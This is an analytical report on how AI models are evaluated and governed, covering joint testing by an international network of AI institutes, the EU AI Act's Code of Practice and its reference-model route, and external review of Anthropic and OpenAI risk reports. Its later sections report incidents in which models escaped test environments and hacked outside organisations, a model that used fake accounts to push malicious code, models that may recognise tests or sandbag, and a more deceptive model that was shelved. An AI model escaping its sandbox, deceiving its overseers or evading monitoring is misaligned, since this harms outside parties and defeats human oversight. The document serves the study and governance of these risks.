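
The temperature result shows how hard it is to give two models equal conditions. Only Model F had additional settings that restricted it to more likely words, so the same temperature allowed Model E much more variety. In the summary of findings, Model F is the one sensitive to temperature, but the detailed results point to Model E. Korea had varied the temperature for a different model in the fraud and leakage tests and found no significant effect.

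Faults in the puzzles caused some failures. One Intercode puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the agents could not download, and both models failed it every time. Keyword searches found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, though more capable models might have worked around them. Reading the transcripts revealed these faults. Every institute that uses the same faulty puzzle will tend to underestimate a model's ability, so close agreement between their scores would not reveal the problem.

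The results also depend on the scoring rule, because both models solved about half of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others. The average score is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant. A government worried about a hacker who can keep trying would care more about the chance of at least one success. A model with a 20% chance on each of ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

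Of the three exercises, the pilot is the best evidence on whether institutes reproduce one another's results, because Singapore ran most of the second exercise itself and the institutes divided up the work in the third. The second and third are better evidence on how settings and scoring affect results.

### The February 2026 principles and later guidance

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

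- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
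- consider different languages and cultures

NIST called the eight principles a "preliminary consensus". They address problems from the joint exercises, but they do not set a number of attempts, a token limit or a pass mark. The three institutes in the pilot could have followed all eight and still reported SQuAD2.0 scores nearly ten points apart.

The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how a capability leads to harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

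The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with more detailed advice in July, in *Best Practice* (2026). It says that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but may vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do at its best, which is called elicitation. It recommends that they refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, since otherwise they may just be fitting the prompts to the test. It also recommends recording which company hosted the model, because hosts can run the same model in ways that change its abilities.

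The guidance covers automatically scored tests, most of which measure ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most issues specific to agents, studies of how much a model helps a human, and how to interpret results. A government would need to know about most of these before relying on another country's safety assessment. The Network plans to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

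Members have also published their own answers to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments, scored by a mix of fixed rules, automated judges and people. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which decision a test could change, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced an article in *Science*, co-authored by the EU AI Office, on how to learn enough about a model's risks without excessive testing.

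Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues that evaluators should share information by default, except for dangerous details and test questions that developers could train on. It also explains why small differences in scores mean little. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

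### What mutual recognition would require

Suppose Britain tests a new model and finds that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Canada could save time by accepting that finding, but it would first need to know that Britain had tested the version on sale in Canada, with the same tools and safeguards. It would also need to know what access the British testers had, especially whether they could switch off the safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

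How hard the British team tried and how it scored the results matter just as much. The team might have stopped after a day when another week of elicitation would have produced a successful attack. Canada would therefore need records of the prompts, attempts and token limits, and evidence that people had checked any automated judge. It would also need enough skilled staff to understand those records, as a nuclear regulator does when it relies on another country's reactor review.

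Such records are hardest to share when the results are most dangerous. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone build one. ISED proposes giving the public a general description and sending more sensitive details to trusted governments, including Network members, under suitable controls. That might work between close allies, but a government outside the trusted group would have to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

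Governments could reasonably act on each other's findings that a model is dangerous well before they accept findings that one is safe, because findings of danger should be easier to trust. If British testers get a model to break into a realistic system, Canada can be fairly confident that the model has that ability, once someone has checked that it didn't exploit a flaw in the test. If the testers fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used poor prompts.

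It also matters what exactly one government recognises:

- **Methods:** Canada agrees that Britain's hacking test is sound, and runs it itself.
- **Results:** Canada accepts Britain's finding that the model solved, say, 30% of the tasks, but decides for itself whether that is too dangerous.
- **Decisions:** Canada accepts Britain's judgement that the model is safe enough to release.

The Network has made most progress on methods, through shared datasets, software and guidance. Recognising each other's test results would save countries more work but would need all the assurances above. Recognising each other's approval decisions would also require the two countries to tolerate similar risks, and many governments do not formally approve AI models at all. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international agency that would certify whole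 national systems of regulation. Countries without a certified system could not import advanced AI chips.

### Two routes towards recognition

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, proposes that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". It also recommends repeating evaluations as models change and adopting common ways to classify risks, describe test conditions and present results. The report is meant for a wide range of countries, including China, which is not a member of the Network.

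*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Oxford, considers only the British institute and the EU AI Office, and sorts their work by how closely they should cooperate. The two could test models together after release, recognise each other's results and agree on who evaluates which systems. They would separately run evaluations that involve sensitive information or privileged access to a model. Each could also set its own limits on acceptable risk, so neither could automatically accept the other's decisions.

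The pilot gives more support to the gradual approach, since three capable institutes at first disagreed about a simple mathematics test. The Oxford brief is more useful on what to share and what to keep separate, but its proposal to divide up the models has a drawback. If Singapore alone had tested Llama, nobody would have had a second score to compare with its first one. Thurnherr and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that both institutes interpret the results separately when the methods are uncertain, but a second interpretation may not reveal a fault in the original test.

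Neither proposal specifies how closely two institutes' results must agree before one institute's results can replace the other's. In a practical trial, both would test several closed models independently, then compare their conclusions about dangerous abilities. If they repeatedly agreed, one institute could start to accept the other's results for similar tests and repeat only a sample.

No government is known to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. Some may have to rely on one informally, because developers do not give every institute access to their models. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, Britain's institute was the only one outside the United States that could test it, according to CEPA. The British institute published its findings within a week, but institutes without access could not check them by running the tests themselves.

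## The European Union: common rules and safe reference models

The EU's AI Act, which the AI Office enforces, places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

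Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. But the legal text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* does not name any protocol, tool or pass mark.

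The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), standardises the procedure for reviewing a model but leaves each developer to choose most of the tests and decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the law, although this is not conclusive proof.

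### From identifying a risk to accepting it

A developer that signs the Code first writes a framework describing how it manages risk across all its models. It then takes each model through four steps before release.

| Step | Common to all developers | Specific to the company or model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four named risks, and a list of broader types to search for others | Scenarios of how this model could cause harm |
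| Analyse risks | Rules on the quality of testing and on estimating probability and severity | Choice of tests, and their results |
| Decide whether risks are acceptable | A duty to set measurable risk levels and leave a safety margin | The levels, the margin and the decision |
| Reduce unacceptable risks | A duty to repeat the assessment before going ahead | Choice of safeguards |

The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Developers must also look for other risks, such as threats to privacy or public mental health, and run open-ended tests to find unexpected behaviour. These duties make developers less likely to miss a risk than they would be under China's fixed list of 31 risks.

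Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and test it with tools like those it will have once deployed. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days long enough for most tests but do not prescribe a benchmark or a number of attempts.

The developer then compares the results with its own risk levels. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer has planned for a more dangerous model. Two developers could find the same hacking ability in their models and reach opposite decisions about release while both following the Code.

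The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, and the public gets only a summary. The report resembles a safety case because it must justify accepting the risks and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It also describes how the developer ran and scored each test, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

Unlike a reactor regulator, the AI Office does not approve models before release. It receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the reasoning in it, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with a few exceptions.

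### The "similarly safe or safer" route

Developers can skip some of this work if a new model poses no more risk than an older one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. Westinghouse is using Vogtle 4 as a reference plant for a similar purpose. Under the Code, the comparison is separate for each risk, so a model may qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A reference model must meet three conditions:

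- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment, the developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
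- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

To treat a new model as similarly safe, the developer must show that:

- it does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question
- the new model scores no higher on relevant, up-to-date "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk
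- no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that the risk is higher

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. A model that qualifies gets these reductions:

| Duty | Ordinary rule | Similarly safe or safer model |
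|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Required, unless the developer searches early and cannot find qualified evaluators | Not required |
| Free access for external evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required |
| Six-monthly report updates for the company's most capable models | Required, with exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
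| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to write a Model Report, which must justify the comparison, and it still has to report serious incidents.

This route is a sensible way to save effort on minor variants. If a developer releases a smaller, weaker version of a chatbot that outside experts have just tested, a second external evaluation will probably find little. But a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a safe reference model without ever having been through the Code's assessment. Such models are now old and weak by current standards, and more than a year of public use is some evidence about their risks, though weaker evidence than the AP600 review that the American regulator reused for the AP1000. The Code also lets the developer, rather than a regulator, decide which earlier conclusions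 still apply.

The permitted margin of error is also vague. A developer could call a four-point difference on a 100-question benchmark negligible. If the new model could then serve as a reference for another, five such steps would allow a rise of 20 points. The Code does not expressly rule this out. Its requirement that newer reference models be fully assessed could reasonably be read to exclude a model that was not externally evaluated, but the AI Office should clarify whether it does.

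A mistake about one reference model can also affect every model compared with it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. The developer must also update its reports within a reasonable time if their reasoning no longer holds, so it cannot ignore a known danger during those six months. But several models could remain on sale in that period without the external evaluation they should have had.

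### A smaller model with new tools

Suppose a company has fully assessed a chatbot called Large, which can search the web. It trains a smaller model, Small, to imitate Large's answers, and sells it as an agent. Small has the same web search, but it can also run commands on a computer connected to the internet and start copies of itself. The company runs two light benchmarks without the new tools:

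| Benchmark | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on dangerous biology | 72% | 65% |
| Writing working attack code in one try | 30% | 20% |

Small scores lower on both. The comparison is reasonable for questions about biology, because Small has less knowledge of the subject and can search the same websites. The company still has to check that Small learned Large's refusals along with its answers. It should also check whether Small could use its new tools to run biological design software that Large could only describe.

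For cyberattacks, the comparison breaks down. Someone using Large has to copy out its code, run it and report any errors. If that person gives up after three tries, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Small can run its own code and try again. With 20 tries, its chance is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

Real attempts are not independent, so these figures overstate the benefit of trying again. But a model that is less likely to succeed on any one attempt can still become more dangerous once it can make many attempts unaided.

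On a fair reading of the Code, Small does not qualify as similarly safe for cyberattacks, because its tools are a known difference that could raise the risk and an agent that attacks computers by itself is a new scenario. Small probably does not qualify for loss of control either, since it can start copies of itself. The company would therefore need external evaluators for both risks, though perhaps not for biology.

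Adding the tools to the benchmark would not fix the comparison. If the company gave both models the same tools, Large would probably still do better, and Small would seem safe. But nobody assessed Large with those tools, so although its risk is acceptable as a chatbot, it may not be as an agent. The company needs to compare Small as it will be sold with Large as it was assessed.

The greater danger is a difference that the company knows about but does not recognise as a risk. The designers of EDF's later reactors knew that they had changed the pipe layout, but did not foresee that the change would promote cracking. Outside testers might notice what a developer has overlooked, but the Code removes the duty to involve them when the developer has concluded that there is nothing new to find. Light benchmarks also share the weaknesses of harm benchmarks, including that models may recognise when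 they are being tested.

The company or its customers may also add new tools after release. The company must reassess the model and update its report before adding tools that materially change what the model can do. If a customer adds tools, the company may not find out for some time, and a customer who modifies the model does not automatically take on a developer's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. Monitoring after release therefore matters. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed with signatories how data on real-world use could support it (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*).

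### Standards that do not yet cover these models

Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Companies that follow one get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to prove a breach. The Code does not offer this protection.

No such standard for the most capable models appears close. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that current standards work concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a separate legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

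Even that work is late. The two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint AI committee in 2021. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). They adopted one of these standards, on quality management, in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission must still review each standard and list it in the EU's official journal before companies can use it to claim the presumption.

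At that pace, a standard that fixed a set of test questions could be out of date by the time it took effect. A standard for how to run, score and report tests would last longer and make different developers' Model Reports easier to compare.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Developers outside the Code must still comply with the law and show by other means that they do. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that they can expect more requests for information.

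The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer for breaking the main rules or for refusing information or access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). According to the European Commission, the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these are not enough.

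The AI Office has few people to do this. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. If each works 1,600 hours a year, they have a yearly total of 64,000 hours for all the models they oversee. That is a fifth of the hours the American nuclear regulator billed for Vogtle's two reactors over more than a decade. The AI Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, but it will have to trust much of what developers report.

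### The first cases

The first known enforcement cases concern incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) attributes this account to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

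Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

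The legal dispute is over whether the Act applies at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code supports this broader reading of the Act, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, since a model can evidently harm outsiders before anyone sells it. Nuclear regulators avoid this gap by requiring separate permission for a reactor's trial operation.

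Serious incidents also matter for the reference route, because an incident involving a reference model may be a good reason to doubt that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer would then have to reconsider every model that relied on the comparison.

### Too vague or too burdensome

More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the EU in 2025 to postpone its AI rules for two years. SecurityWeek reported that they called EU regulations "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

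The complaint about vagueness has some merit. A developer has to decide what counts as a "material" increase in risk, a "negligible" margin or an "appropriate" test, and a company that wants to release its model quickly has a reason to interpret these words in its own favour. Supporters reply that the Code is much clearer than the Act. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that it turns broad duties into concrete standards, and CSET called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects. Critics and supporters may both be right, since the Code is clear about which steps a developer must take but gives little detail on how good the results must be.

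The burden depends mainly on how many companies the rules cover. The chapter's lead authors assumed only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For such companies, a few weeks of testing is a modest demand compared with the cost of building a leading model. But the lead authors warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the leaders. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add other criteria or give developers a quick way to contest their inclusion. They also wanted regular updates to the Code, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office.

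More precise rules would answer the complaint about vagueness, but they could create the problem Vogtle's builders had when the certified design fixed too many details. The AI Office could start with the reference route, where a few definitions would help most. It could say how large a difference in scores is negligible, and rule that a model with significant new tools cannot use the route for the risks those tools affect until someone outside the company has tested the model with them. Developers of ordinary smaller versions would then have less to argue about, and the AI Office could spend more of its limited time on the models that differ most from their references.

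## Model-by-model review at Anthropic and OpenAI

Model Reports under the EU's Code resemble the risk reports that Anthropic has been writing since 2025. The nonprofit evaluator METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger, unreleased model called Model 2. One part deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. For example, a model working inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2,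 new alignment concerns* (2026).

### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. "Pervasive" misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in some circumstances.

| Subject | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| Ability to cause harm unnoticed | Models are unlikely to have much of it |
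| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | A severe case is very unlikely |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm from severe cases is low |
| Safeguards against known and context-dependent misalignment | They are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment | They are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
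| Threat modelling | Anthropic has considered the possible dangers well enough |
| Misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | The risk is low |

A model could cause a catastrophe only if it had harmful tendencies, it could act on them unnoticed, and the safeguards failed. Anthropic argues that each of these conditions is unlikely. It worries more about its own staff's use of the models than about customers' use.

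Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment, so its argument depends heavily on the claim that a severe case is very unlikely to arise. It offers four kinds of evidence for this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Taken separately, two of these lead Anthropic to conclude that a severe case is "unlikely", and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong argument only if they do not share a fault.

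Suppose, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is pervasively misaligned. Testers then find nothing wrong, using methods that would catch such a model 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The remaining chance of misalignment is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If the model can usually recognise a test and behave well during it, the same methods might catch it only 20% of the time. The remaining chance would then be

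(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

In that case, a clean result would offer hardly any reassurance, and the experience with earlier models would also be in doubt if Anthropic had judged them by similar tests. Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often and be better at acting covertly than it realises, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

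### What METR found

In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

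METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing affects how long the conclusion will remain true. A model that cannot sabotage a company unnoticed poses little risk of doing so, whatever its tendencies, but its successor may be able to. Anthropic already considered Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. A common harm score could not have revealed this weakness in the conclusion, because it does not separate inability from unwillingness.

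The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No benchmark could have shown this either, because benchmarks test the model and not how the company monitors it.

METR has also found plain errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

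METR has since reviewed the same part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had said, with less confidence than before, that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its progress.

Individual review can also uncover mistakes in training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed. The company had repeatedly exposed models' written reasoning to the graders that score their work. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly, and monitors that read the reasoning could miss the problem. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and run agents with access to sensitive resources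 without monitoring them. An assessor who knows about these mistakes can decide which test results to distrust.

### Why some risks need realistic tests

Many safety tests consist of describing a situation to a model and asking what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that such answers are a poor guide to how a model will behave as an agent. Their argument concerns what a model tends to do (its propensities), not what it can do (its capabilities).

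In one of their examples, a model learns that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training. The example tests whether the model, which has access to the company's files and could secretly copy itself, would do so. An agent in a real company would never see such a tidy summary. It might see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement, and nobody would have suggested that it copy itself.

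A questionnaire also usually offers a few possible answers, while an agent can run commands, see what happens and try something else. The agent works through a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its planning. To predict an agent's conduct from a questionnaire, an assessor has to assume that the model's answers still apply when it runs in a scaffold, and that its behaviour in one situation carries over to others. The assessor also has to assume that the model can predict its own behaviour and will report it honestly.

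Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence against these assumptions is preliminary and the question remains open. Their case is still persuasive, because anyone who uses questionnaire scores to judge agents' safety needs some evidence that the scores predict what agents do.

A test by Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a questionnaire could miss. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle and real internet access, and ran it without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A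 harm benchmark can show whether a model refuses a request for malicious code, but here nobody had asked the model to attack the developer. It did so while doing a task it was allowed to do.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. The result is strong evidence that the model can behave this way, but much weaker evidence of how often it would, especially with its usual safeguards on.

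Realistic tests can also do damage, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of its cyber tests. But a model may find it easier to recognise a test without internet access, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the tests.

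Preparing for outside review has itself turned up evidence. After its models' earlier break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

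This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar cases, although Claude might fail to recognise some kinds of misconduct by models like itself. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the supposedly isolated models connected to the internet. Tests designed for particular models can therefore also have a common-cause failure if they share equipment.

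### OpenAI's shelved model and staged reviews

OpenAI has shown that an individual review can stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

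OpenAI presumably took its tests seriously, since it delayed a major product, but an outsider would need to see its standard and both models' results to judge whether the standard was strict enough. OpenAI had other reasons for caution. In August, it had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model called Astra might meet its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It was also tightening security after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

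On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of training, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

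It is sensible to require this documentation during training, since models at both companies have caused harm before release. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company divides its safeguards into stages:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet access during frontier training |
| Use by OpenAI staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
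| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

A model, like a reactor, must pass a review before it moves to the next stage, so each review can concentrate on the dangers new to that stage. During research, assessors mainly need to know whether the model can escape. Once staff are using it, assessors also need to know what it does with access to the company's systems.

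OpenAI says it can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Outsiders could check this fairly easily by giving the order and timing the response. But a fast shutdown does little good if nobody realises that one is needed, and it would be much harder to check whether monitoring is "close" enough, because outsiders would have to know what the monitors miss.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

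Both companies have since given outside assessors more access. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these terms with those of METR's earlier misalignment review.

| | Misalignment review | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's assessors, from November |
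|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Embedded access within an agreed scope |
| Subject | One section of the report | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic cannot veto it | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic could redact anything, but redacted nothing | Anthropic can redact information in narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

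Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR's team can use much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can redact some kinds of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

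OpenAI had already given some outside testers considerable access. It says that cybersecurity and biosafety specialists tested models with and without their safeguards, and that several other organisations could read the models' reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can.

Redaction can matter a lot even when a company has given up its veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible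 interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR usefully disclosed how Anthropic had used its redaction rights, so readers at least know that the published evidence is incomplete. A good rule for both companies would be to let the assessor publicly describe each important redaction and say whether it affects the conclusion, which is roughly what METR already does.

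Payment can influence an assessor in subtler ways. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for risk assessments and other work, so it should not need fees from the companies it reviews, though it still needs their permission to see confidential information.

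### Scarce experts and uncertain independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would generally have a conflict of interest.

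He is right about authority. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, but METR works at Anthropic by agreement. On independence, METR's record is better than he suggests. It called the misalignment report far from adequate when Anthropic could have vetoed the review. But it still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and a company can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have not yet included such a finding.

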